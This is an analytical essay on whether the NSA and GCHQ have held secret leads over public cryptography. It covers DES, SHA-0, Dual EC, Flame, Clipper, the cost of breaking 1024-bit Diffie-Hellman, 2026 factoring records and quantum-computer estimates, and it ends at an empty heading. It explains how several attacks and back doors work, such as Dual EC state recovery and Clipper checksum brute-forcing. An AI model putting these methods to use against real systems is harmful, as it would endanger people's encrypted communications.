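Few pairs follow the whole path, because the probabilities for each round multiply. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) lists the rules that Coppersmith and his IBM colleagues used to make the product tiny. Under one rule, if two inputs to an S-box differ in a single bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, which spreads the differences into more S-boxes in later rounds. Another rule limits each output difference to at most eight of the 32 pairs, and the example above is at that limit.

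The attacker's best path passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. IBM's designers had spotted this danger and arranged the S-boxes to make such a path as unlikely to succeed as they could. The chance of getting through two rounds this way is 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. An attacker has to do this six times to cover the 12 rounds that matter, so the overall chance is roughly 1 in 160 trillion. The best published version of the attack also needs about 160 trillion chosen messages. Trying every key would take about 400 times as many encryptions, but an attacker can do those on their own computers. The differential attack would require the target machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker.

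Coppersmith says that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, they kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers. The method became public about 16 years later, in 1990, when Sean Murphy published it in an attack on a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, soon applied it to DES. According to an encyclopedia article reproduced by SolarSPELL, they found that the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have, which strongly suggested that the designers had known about it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* includes a last-minute note that Coppersmith had confirmed this.

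It is less clear who found the method first. NSA's *Richard “Dickie” George*, a tribute to one of its mathematicians, credits him with creating it. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), George says that the NSA changed the S-boxes to make them stronger and put in no back door. Coppersmith describes the S-boxes as the work of IBM's team. Both institutions have an interest in claiming the credit, and if the NSA did have the method before IBM, its lead over the public was longer than 16 years. The SolarSPELL article also quotes accounts in which the NSA strengthened the S-boxes while pressing for a key of only 48 bits. An agency with powerful computers might well want a cipher with no mathematical shortcuts and a key short enough for it to try every possibility.

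The people who distrusted the S-boxes correctly suspected that someone was hiding something, but it was a strength rather than a weakness. An agency would be about as likely to leave the tables unexplained in either case, so the lack of explanation was decent evidence of secret knowledge but poor evidence of a trap door.

The secret knowledge also had limits. Around 1993 Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which looks for combinations of message bits and encrypted bits that match slightly more or less often than chance. It needs roughly a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. IBM had made sure that no single output bit of an S-box was too predictable in this way. A stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have protected DES better, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the criteria did not include one.

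The simplest explanation is that nobody at IBM or the NSA knew about linear cryptanalysis in 1974, so they were far ahead on differential cryptanalysis but not on this closely related technique. But the NSA could have known about it without telling IBM. It might also have thought protection against it unnecessary, since Coppersmith considered even Matsui's attack much harder in practice than trying every key.

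### The correction to SHA-0

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint rather than the whole file, so someone who can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision) can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful one. The NSA designed a hash function, now known as SHA-0, which became a US standard in May 1993. In April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had discovered a "minor flaw" in it. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) said that the flaw made the standard less secure than people had thought, but did not say what the flaw was. The corrected version, SHA-1, followed in April 1995.

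SHA-0 and SHA-1 differ in a single operation. Both expand each 16-word block of the message into 80 words by combining earlier words. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words. SHA-1 also rotates the bits of each new word by one place, which mixes the positions.

Chabaud and Joux, in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, showed in 1998 why the shift mattered. Without it, the stretching splits into 32 identical small problems, each with only 65,536 possible inputs, so they could check every input for patterns of changes that cancel out by the end. Their attack finds a collision in about 2<sup>61</sup> steps, about half a million times faster than the 2<sup>80</sup> that a good function of this size should require. The same method gained nothing against SHA-1, so the NSA's unexplained change had improved security.

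The NSA's lead was about four years, but outsiders might have taken longer if the correction had not shown them where to look. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French defence research centre, so the "public" discovery came from another government's employees, who were free to publish. Despite its expertise, the NSA had designed the function with the flaw and found it only after the standard was in force.

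### A random number generator with a possible back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. Dual EC is a standard method for producing them, based on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the starting point and the result is hard, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on that difficulty. At each step, Dual EC calculates a secret number, then multiplies Q by it to get the output and P by it to get the next internal state.

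In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that there must be some number e that gives P when multiplied by Q. Whoever chose the two points could have picked e first and kept it. Dual EC withholds 16 bits of each output, so an attacker who knows e tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, reconstructs the point behind the output and multiplies it by e. This gives the generator's next internal state, which lets the attacker predict everything it produces from then on, including secret keys. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, 32 bytes of output are enough for the attack.

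By then the security company RSA had already made Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software, in 2004, according to Niederhagen in *Dual EC*, a 2015 history of the affair. Several researchers published other weaknesses in early 2006, but NIST approved the generator that June anyway. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had created Dual EC with a back door, according to Project Bullrun. The 2015 history also describes how the design escaped changes that would have destroyed the back door.

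Shumow and Ferguson had shown only that somebody could know e. Their evidence was still much stronger than the case against the DES S-boxes, because they could explain exactly how the back door would work, and the standard didn't say where Q had come from. An honest designer could have removed the doubt by generating Q in a way that anyone could check.

The NSA's advantage with the Dual EC DRBG back door came from having a secret number, e, rather than from knowing better mathematics. A Canadian company, Certicom, understood the back door by 2005 and applied for patents on ways to exploit or avoid it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the NSA knew by 2005 at the latest, and anyone could read the patent application from July 2006. Outsiders could learn the method from it but could not use the back door without e.

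George gave his assurances about DES in February 2011, when Dual EC had been in NIST's standard for more than four years. He said, "I don't think we were good enough to sneak things in" without public cryptographers noticing. Public cryptographers did notice Dual EC, but it stayed in the standard.

### The forged Windows update

Security researchers announced in May 2012 that they had discovered Flame, a spying program that infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Microsoft update. Its makers had obtained a Microsoft signature on a harmless-looking certificate and transferred it to a second certificate that let them sign software. This worked because both certificates had the same fingerprint under MD5, an old hash function that one Microsoft licensing service still used.

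Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, helped invent this kind of attack in 2007, and his group released working software for it in June 2009. Using a tool he had written to detect such forgeries, he found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack rather than the published version he had expected. CWI dated the forgery to February 2010 and quoted Stevens as saying that it had "required world-class cryptanalysis".

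In a closer study, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the method from the one surviving certificate. They found no sign of superior techniques, and several parts were worse than published ones. With the settings that best fit the evidence, each attempt took about 27 times as many steps as the public attack. Even with ideal settings, it would have taken about four times as many, although specialised hardware might have made up some of the difference. An attempt needed about 40,000 hours of processor time, or three days on 560 processor cores, which some university groups could have managed.

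An anonymous reviewer of Fillinger and Stevens' paper suggested that the effort the forgery's makers put into a new variant of the collision attack also indicates an upper limit on their computing power. Someone with about 50,000 times as much could have simply searched for a collision without the clever method.

Fillinger and Stevens think it unlikely that an agency with better methods deliberately used a mediocre one, because in 2010 nobody outside knew that so much could be learned from a single certificate, and anyone who was worried could have used the public software. The variant was probably in development before that software came out, which would explain why its makers needed their own. The *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had created Flame. If so, Flame is rare direct evidence that a government's attack was worse than the published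 one, though it is evidence about only one team.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities listen in when they had legal permission. The NSA designed its cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Before a call, each chip had to send a 128-bit field containing the call's key, encrypted so that the government could recover it. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, which it verified with a 16-bit checksum.

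The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, a related device, invited him to experiment with it and agreed that he could publish the results. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how he realised that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed random fields to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that field to the other person. The two chips would encrypt normally, but the government could not use the field. Blaze circulated a paper on the flaw in the spring of 1994, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

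NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the access feature with enough effort. It quoted Blaze's estimate that this would take 28 minutes, which is too long to wait before a phone call. The researchers may have known about the weakness, since any engineer would know how many values a 16-bit checksum has. But NIST said so only after Blaze had found the problem, and a government embarrassed by a real mistake would have had good reason to make the same claim.

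Blaze showed that an outsider with a card and a computer could quickly find a way around the one feature that distinguished Clipper from ordinary encryption. But he did not break Skipjack, and his method did not let anyone read other people's calls, so the flaw he found is poor evidence about how good the NSA was at breaking ciphers.

### How long the leads lasted

In the table, a lead starts at the earliest date with evidence that an agency or its partner had the knowledge, and ends when someone published or discovered it in public.

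| Knowledge | Known in secret | Known in public | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 (GCHQ) | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 (GCHQ) | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | August 1976 on paper, possibly from 1974 (GCHQ) | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM and the NSA) | 1990 | About 16 years |
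| Flaw in SHA-0 | April 1994 (NSA) | 1998 | About 4 years |
| How to exploit Dual EC | 2004 or 2005 (NSA) | July 2006 in a patent application, August 2007 more widely | About 1 to 3 years |
| Flame's variant of the MD5 attack | February 2010 (unknown, reportedly US and Israel) | June 2012 | 2 years 4 months, but a more efficient attack was already public |
| How to bypass Clipper's access feature | Before Blaze, according to NIST | 1994 | Unknown |

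The leads seem to shrink over time, and the growth of cryptography outside governments may be the reason. Cocks recalls that in the 1970s very few people outside governments had a professional interest in the subject. By the 1990s, universities and companies employed many people who did. But the trend is uncertain because the table contains only a handful of dissimilar cases. Differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers, while the SHA-0 flaw affected a single function. One of the shortest leads, on the Diffie-Hellman exchange, also dates from the 1970s, which doesn't fit the trend.

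The table can include only leads that have ended, so it would show a downward trend even if leads had not become shorter. Suppose that agencies have made one discovery every year since 1970, and that half of their leads last four years and half last 16. By the end of 2026, outsiders could have learned of every discovery made through 2010, but only of those with four-year leads from 2011 to 2022. The average lead would seem to have dropped from ten years to four. This matters less for the 1990s, because a 16-year lead that began in 1994 would have ended in 2010.

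A case enters the table only if someone outside the agency finds the same thing and the agency then admits it knew first, or a leak or captured software reveals it. GCHQ admitted this 20 years after outsiders had published RSA. If the NSA knew about linear cryptanalysis before Matsui, the table is missing a lead that nobody can measure. Agencies also rarely announce that outsiders have beaten them, so the table probably omits many leads of zero. These omissions push the average in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

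The base rate for an agency knowing some cryptographic result that the public does not is clearly not negligible. It is lower for a mathematical break that defeats a widely used public-key method with little computation, because the table contains no example of one. The theory that the NSA already knew of an elliptic-curve weakness requires such a break, whereas the estimate that it could break 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman assumes only a published method and a very large budget. The lack of an example should lower the odds only a little, because an agency that could read much of the world's encrypted traffic would have more reason to keep quiet than GCHQ ever had, and it might still be keeping the break secret.

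## Estimating whether the NSA could break 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman

Outsiders can sometimes estimate whether an agency could break a cipher without learning the agency's secrets. They need a published attack, the cost of running it and some idea of the agency's budget. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) estimated this for Diffie-Hellman key exchange with 1024-bit numbers, which was then very common on the internet. They concluded that the NSA could plausibly afford to break this key exchange, and that leaked NSA documents described a system that would suit the attack.

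### Why sharing a prime is dangerous

Two computers that use Diffie-Hellman agree on a large prime and a starting number. Each raises the starting number to a secret power, divides the result by the prime, and sends the other only the remainder. An eavesdropper who can work out either secret power from its remainder can calculate the shared key. Programmers often reused the same few primes because suitable ones take some effort to generate and reuse seemed harmless. Many programs adopted the same 1024-bit prime from a set published in 1998.

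Most of the computation in the best published attack depends only on the prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the starting number is 2. Raising 2 to a power then means starting from 1 and doubling repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The attacker first makes a table of how many doublings it takes to reach various small primes, such as 24 for 5 and 9 for 7. Multiplying two numbers adds their counts, so 35, which is 5 times 7, takes 33 doublings. Suppose the attacker then intercepts the number 17. Doubling it three times gives 136, which leaves a remainder of 35. So 17 takes three fewer doublings than 35, which means the secret power is 30. The attacker can use the same table on anyone else who uses 101.

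For a prime of realistic size, making the table takes a huge amount of computation. Computers first search for numbers that have only small prime factors, which is called sieving. Each of these numbers gives an equation, and the linear algebra step then solves millions or billions of these equations together. Once the table is made, each intercepted connection needs only a fairly short calculation.

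Adrian and colleagues tried this on 512-bit primes, which many servers still accepted because of US export rules from the 1990s. Each table took about a week to make, and a typical connection then took 70 seconds to break. They decrypted their own test connections to the FBI's website, which used a 512-bit prime until April 2015. They also discovered Logjam, an attack in which someone between a browser and a server tricks both into using a 512-bit prime. It worked against 8.4% of the million most popular web domains.

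The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *NSA in P/poly* that theoretical cryptographers had known for at least a decade that most of the work could be reused. The people who built internet software learned this later.

### The price of one prime

To estimate the computing time needed to break a 1024-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues first estimated it for a 768-bit prime, which nobody had yet publicly broken. Their figure was 36,500 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. By the standard formula for the attack's running time, a 1024-bit prime is about 1,220 times harder, which gives roughly 45 million core-years. Aaronson roughly calculated about 100 million core-years from the 512-bit results.

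An attacker who could build custom chips would use them for the sieving instead of ordinary processors. The researchers updated a 2007 chip design and estimated that three million chips could finish the sieving in a year. At about $2 per chip, plus $2 million for design, that would cost only about $8 million.

The linear algebra was much more expensive. Titan, then the most powerful supercomputer in the United States, would have taken 117 years to do it. Titan cost $94 million, so enough copies to finish in one year would have cost $11 billion. An earlier study had estimated that special chips would make this step 80 times cheaper for factoring. Adrian and colleagues "optimistically" assumed the same saving for discrete logarithms, which brings the price down to about $140 million. They rounded this to "hundreds of millions of dollars" for a machine that could break one prime a year. If special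 chips had made the step only eight times cheaper, the machine would have cost about $1.4 billion.

The researchers estimated that breaking the prime most common on web servers would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second prime, they estimated, would expose connections to 26% of servers using SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, and 66% of servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that companies use to connect their offices and staff.

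Edward Snowden's leaks included the classified US intelligence budget request for 2013. The programme that contains the NSA had received $10.5 billion the year before. The request prioritised "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" and included increases of around $100 million for each of two code-breaking programmes, which would have brought "cryptanalytic IT services" to $247 million and another, identified only as "program C", to $360 million. A machine costing a few hundred million dollars would have fitted within budgets of that size, especially if the NSA spread the cost over several years.

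Although the budget is good evidence that the NSA could afford the machine, it is weak evidence that the agency bought one, because a code-breaking agency would request money for code-breaking either way. Gutmann (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, made this point on a cryptography mailing list, saying officials could have written the same words fifty years earlier about Russian communications. He also gave little weight to a 2012 magazine article in which unnamed former officials described a code-breaking breakthrough. He thought their description fitted the Dual EC back door better than a break of 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman, and that it would also fit many other weaknesses.

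Alex Halderman, who co-wrote the paper, told Aaronson that if the NSA had not carried out the attack, he would like to understand why not, since the agency could afford it and would have got very good value for money.

### What the leaked VPN documents describe

The German magazine *Der Spiegel* published NSA documents about a system for decrypting VPN traffic. When two VPN devices connect, they first exchange messages called a handshake, which include their Diffie-Hellman remainders. They then encrypt everything else with keys derived from the handshake. According to the documents, an NSA collection system called TURMOIL picked out connections of interest and sent their handshakes to powerful computers at NSA headquarters and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It held the encrypted traffic for up to 15 minutes while the computers tried to find the key. The NSA's target was 100,000 keys an hour.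 The system seems to have worked without interfering in the connections.

The system needed both sides of the handshake. Messages in opposite directions can take different routes across the internet, so the NSA had to go to considerable trouble to match them up. The system also needed the "pre-shared key", a kind of password that some VPN devices use to recognise each other, and the NSA kept a database of these. Someone calculating discrete logarithms would need exactly this information, but someone who had broken AES, a cipher that protects the traffic itself, would not. Adrian and colleagues also found that most of the VPN servers they could test chose the same 1024-bit prime even when offered stronger ones.

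The documents also show that the NSA had planted software on some VPN devices. This let analysts decrypt traffic without the handshake, so it was probably a separate operation. Gutmann objected that all the specific successes in the Snowden documents involved things like stolen keys and tampered hardware. He also argued that Diffie-Hellman becomes irrelevant once the NSA has the pre-shared key. That is true only if the NSA is willing to impersonate one of the devices, because an eavesdropper who only listens still needs the Diffie-Hellman secret.

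A more serious alternative is that some devices chose their secret powers with a random number generator that the NSA could predict, such as Dual EC, which Juniper Networks used in its NetScreen VPN devices. An eavesdropper would then still need the handshake and any pre-shared key, but would not have to calculate a discrete logarithm. However, this would have worked only on some makes of device, whereas the NSA's system seems to have worked on many. It also would not have needed such powerful computers, although the NSA may have wanted those for guessing pre-shared keys, which the documents also mention. The documents are therefore stronger evidence that the NSA was somehow obtaining Diffie-Hellman secrets than that it had broken a 1024-bit prime.

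The target of 100,000 keys an hour is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' estimate that, once the table for a 1024-bit prime existed, each connection would still take about 30 core-days. Nearly 3,000 cores could break one connection within the 15-minute limit, but breaking 100,000 separate connections an hour would take 72 million cores. The proposed sieving chips would match about 10 million cores, enough for roughly 14,000 connections an hour if they could handle the whole calculation. This doesn't rule out the attack, because one handshake can lead to several keys, the NSA may have counted keys it obtained in other ways, and better software might have helped.

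In *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (Princeton CITP, 2015), Halderman and Nadia Heninger said their explanation fitted the known details better than any other, but acknowledged that "we can't prove for certain that NSA is doing this". They had read the leaked documents before comparing them with their explanation, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

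### How much traffic the attack would reach

Other experts mainly disputed how many connections were exposed. Paul Wouters, a developer of the VPN software Libreswan, argued in *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken* (2015) that the 66% figure for VPNs was far too high. He explained that a server often cannot tell who is connecting until after the first messages, so it may accept a weak prime at first and refuse it later, once it knows which settings apply. A scanner without a password cannot get far enough to see the refusal.

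The researchers also left out every server that rejected all their proposals, and Wouters pointed out that this would include servers configured to refuse weak primes. They could test only 44% of the servers that answered. If all the others were safe, the share of exposed VPN servers would fall from 66% to about 29%, before allowing for the false alarms Wouters described.

Halderman promised further measurements, according to Threatpost's *Fewer IPsec VPN Connections at Risk from Weak Diffie-Hellman*. A colleague of his accepted some of the criticism but said Wouters had misunderstood how the researchers ran their scans. Both sides agreed that a great many VPNs were badly configured. Wouters said the researchers' finding that about 90% of servers would accept the 1024-bit prime matched his 15 years of experience, and he blamed administrators who were afraid to touch old Cisco equipment.

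Eyal Ronen and RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir reported their own scan of websites in a comment under Wouters' post. About 19% of the secure sites among the top million chose Diffie-Hellman, close to the original result. But only 4.5% of the top 1,000 did, and 2% of the top 100, which include the email services and social networks that most interest an intelligence agency. According to a leaked GCHQ document they cited, probably from late 2012, only 5% of the encrypted web traffic GCHQ observed used Diffie-Hellman.

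Gutmann thought these proportions would have made the machine hard to justify. Most secure web traffic then used RSA to exchange keys, so he argued that a request for hundreds of millions of dollars to attack Diffie-Hellman "wouldn't have got you very far". Wouters disagreed, despite his doubts about the 66%. He said there was much less VPN traffic, but it was far more interesting to spies. If he was right, the case for building the machine depended mostly on VPNs.

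### How the estimate held up

In 2016 Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues broke a 768-bit prime, the first real test of the cost model. They needed about 5,000 core-years, a seventh of the prediction. The linear algebra took 920 core-years instead of the predicted 28,500. Software had improved, and the 2015 estimate had left out a known technique that makes this step much smaller. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) then revised their figures for 1024 bits.

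| Breaking one 1024-bit prime | 2015 estimate | 2019 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sieving | 10 million core-years | About 5 million core-years |
| Linear algebra | 35 million core-years | About 1.1 million core-years |
| Special hardware to finish in a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About $13 million |
| Each connection afterwards | 30 core-days | 30 core-days |

The new total is still rough. The researchers warned that estimates based on the formula are often wrong by a factor of 10, and they assumed that special chips would make the linear algebra 80 times cheaper. Thomé (2017), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, put the work at about 10 million core-years rather than 6 million, but he was one of the paper's authors, so his estimate is not an independent check. Some of the savings also came from software written after 2015, and the NSA may not have had anything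 similar in 2013.

Even so, a machine ten times as expensive as the 2019 estimate would cost $130 million, not much more than the increase that the NSA's "program C" sought for a single year. At that price, Gutmann's objection about the budget is much weaker. It seems more likely than not that the NSA broke at least one widely used 1024-bit prime. The main reason to think so is that the attack was cheap for an agency of its size and would have let it read traffic it badly wanted to read. The leaked documents add some support, but those the researchers cite don't show how the NSA found the keys.

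Such a machine would be less useful now. Google's Chrome browser dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman after the paper came out, and a commentary in Communications of the ACM urged websites to move to a newer protocol that supports elliptic curves. Nobody has published a practical way to do most of the work of breaking elliptic curves in advance. Adrian and colleagues also estimated that a 2048-bit prime would be about a billion times harder to break than a 1024-bit one, so no plausible budget would pay for it without a better method.

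### The factoring records of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number from a list of public challenges. The previous record, set in February 2020, was 829 bits. Gudipati (2026) recorded Lu's result the next day in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Cook calculated in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key has about 74 bits of security. Lu gave few details at first, and Scientific American doubted his remark that he had used "good old paper and pencil". According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), he had used Devin, an AI coding agent made by his employer, Cognition.

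Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with the company's AI model Claude. In both cases the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are also used to train AI models, and ran it on otherwise idle machines. Weis said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs in data centres.

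These computations factored numbers, and breaking a Diffie-Hellman prime of the same size takes more work. The running-time formula implies that factoring a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard as factoring an 896-bit one. Breaking a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime is another five to ten times as hard, according to estimates by Thomé and by Adrian and colleagues, so it would take roughly 150 to 300 times as much work as Weis's computation. But breaking one Diffie-Hellman prime can expose millions of servers, whereas each RSA key normally belongs to one owner and an attacker must start again for the next.

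The records support the view that 1024-bit keys are within reach of a rich organisation today. They are much weaker evidence of what the NSA could do in 2013, when chips were far slower. But they also show that a public record can be a misleading guide to what is possible. The 829-bit record stood for more than six years, then fell twice in 16 days once people had adapted existing software to better hardware. Factoring a larger number had probably been affordable for some time, but nobody had made the effort in public. For the same reason, the lack of a public 1024-bit computation in 2015 was weak evidence that the NSA hadn't done one.

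## Could the NSA have a secret quantum computer?

The NSA could not break 2048-bit RSA or a good elliptic curve with ordinary computers and published methods, but a large quantum computer would break both. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that by 2013 the agency was trying to build one and was roughly level with university laboratories. Whether it could be far ahead now depends on how big the machine must be, how close public machines have come, and how much of the remaining work could go unnoticed.

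### What the leaked documents described

The documents, which the *Washington Post* reported on in January 2014, described an effort to build "a cryptologically useful quantum computer" as part of a $79.7 million research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets. According to Benton's *NSA seeks to build quantum computer*, much of the work took place under classified contracts at a laboratory in College Park, Maryland, inside room-sized metal boxes that block electromagnetic leaks.

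The programme's goals were modest. *NSA keys into quantum computing* (Cartwright, 2014) reported that the agency expected to have "complete quantum control on two semiconductor qubits" by the end of September 2013. Physicists in Innsbruck had linked 14 atomic qubits three years earlier. Jonathan Home of ETH Zurich thought the semiconductor was probably silicon, because the documents mention a noise-reduction technique that researchers rarely use on superconducting qubits. If so, the NSA may have been slightly ahead of open laboratories, which had shown control only of single qubits in silicon.

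The *Post* concluded that the NSA saw itself as "neck and neck" with laboratories sponsored by the European Union and the Swiss government. Techdirt's *NSA Trying To Build A Quantum Computer To Crack Lots Of Encryption* (2014) quotes a sentence from the documents about the "geographic scope" narrowing from a global effort to those two places. That sentence could describe which foreign laboratories the agency was watching rather than how it ranked itself. The two-qubit goal is clearer evidence because it was written for internal use, not to mislead the public. But Snowden may not have had access to the agency's most secret projects.

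Few physicists were surprised by the Snowden leak. Raymond Laflamme of the University of Waterloo rated his surprise at zero out of ten. *Snowden's Latest Leak* (Resnick and Koren, 2014) reports that the NSA had openly set up a quantum institute with the University of Maryland and NIST in 2006, and had acknowledged in 2009 that its research included quantum computing. Christopher Monroe, a Maryland physicist who had worked with the agency, said "It's all in the open" in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *The NSA's Quantum Code-Breaking Research Is No Secret*.

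Scott Aaronson told the *Post* it seemed improbable that the NSA could be so far ahead without anybody knowing. He also saw little motive for a crash programme, because the agency had easier ways to read people's email, such as back doors and pressure on companies. The motive may be stronger now, because a quantum computer becomes more valuable as those easier methods stop working. Google and Yahoo were already adding encryption when the story came out, according to *NSA eyes encryption-breaking 'quantum' machine* (2014).

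### How large the machine would have to be

To break a cipher, a quantum computer needs enough logical qubits to hold the calculation and must complete a great many steps without a fatal error. The step that takes the most resources is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Researchers first count the logical qubits and Toffoli gates that an attack needs, then assume a type of hardware and work out the number of physical qubits and the running time.

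In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys, in eight hours. Schneier (2019) pointed out in *Factoring 2048-bit Numbers Using 20 Million Qubits* that existing machines had barely 50 to 100 qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduced the time to 2.66 days on a million qubits, with an attack that uses 2,358 logical qubits and just under a billion Toffoli gates.

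Elliptic curves are easier targets because their keys are much shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a Google paper, estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve with 1,200 logical qubits would take 90 million Toffoli gates and 23 minutes. With 1,450 logical qubits, it would take 70 million gates and 18 minutes.

| Target | Published | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Running time |
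|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 2019 | Standard superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | 2025 | Standard superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| RSA-2048 | November 2026 | Standard superconducting | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| RSA-2048 | October 2026 | Superconducting "cat" qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | March 2026 | Standard superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |

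The very low figure for cat qubits comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). A cat qubit suppresses one of the two kinds of qubit error, and the estimate assumes that this kind never happens. The more cautious standard estimates assume one error per 1,000 operations and connections only between neighbouring qubits, which is roughly what Google's chips already achieve on a small scale.

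Machines that use single atoms, held in place by lasers, as qubits might also need fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes designs with about 19,000 to 26,000 atoms for a 256-bit elliptic curve and 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048. The design in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) needs five to seven times as many for the same RSA key, so these totals depend heavily on the design. Google's researchers estimate that basic operations on atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips. At that pace, a computation that takes 20 minutes on a superconducting chip would take between 33 hours and two weeks.

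### What public machines could do in late 2026

Google's Willow chip has 105 superconducting qubits. In December 2024, Google used it to show that spreading a logical qubit over more physical qubits made it more reliable. Any large quantum computer depends on this effect. Google plans to build a computer with a million physical qubits, but Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists no date for it.

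Atomic machines have grown in size more quickly. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review published in August, describes an array of 6,100 atoms at the California Institute of Technology, another that maintained more than 3,000 atoms for over two hours by replacing lost ones, and a third that held about 11,000. But holding atoms in place is much easier than computing with them.

The number of logical qubits is rising too. Bischoff put the record at just under 100 in July 2026, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Many of these qubits are only lightly protected against errors. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), a team from IBM and the University of Chicago used 76 physical qubits for a computation on 70 logical ones. With so few to spare, the team could detect many errors but not correct them, so it discarded the runs that failed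 a check. The computation included 468 T gates, according to *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026). T gates are also resource-intensive, and a Toffoli gate takes several of them. Discarding bad runs would not work for a computation with 90 million Toffoli gates, because practically every run would contain an error.

Quantinuum has reported a failure rate of 0.0005% on its Helios processor, which *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) called a record low. If each Toffoli gate in the elliptic-curve attack failed at that rate, the attack would still have about 450 failures. Helios has 98 physical qubits, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) reported that in a separate project, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran useful algorithms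 on up to 12 logical qubits, but that the researchers said they had not protected the whole computation from errors.

| | Public record | Needed for a 256-bit curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting qubits (Willow) | 105 | About 500,000 | 4,800 |
| Atoms held at once | About 11,000 | About 26,000 | 2.4 |
| Logical qubits | Just under 100 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Expensive gates in one computation | 468 | 90 million | 190,000 |

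For RSA-2048, the ratio of required to available superconducting qubits is about 9,500. The ratio for resource-intensive gates is the most daunting, at about 190,000, but closing that gap would not take that many times as much equipment. Once error correction works well, each increase in the size of a logical qubit divides its error rate again, so a moderately larger machine could run far longer, and progress may come in jumps.

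Most of the progress since 2019 toward breaking RSA-2048 with superconducting machines has been theoretical. The best machines then had up to about 100 qubits, and the estimated requirement was 20 million, or 200,000 times as many. That ratio has since fallen by a factor of 21, almost entirely because better algorithms and error correction cut the estimate by a factor of 20, to 1 million qubits. Even if the NSA had secretly cut it by another factor of 20, it would still need 50,000 good superconducting qubits, nearly 500 times as many as Willow has.

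### What a hidden machine would require

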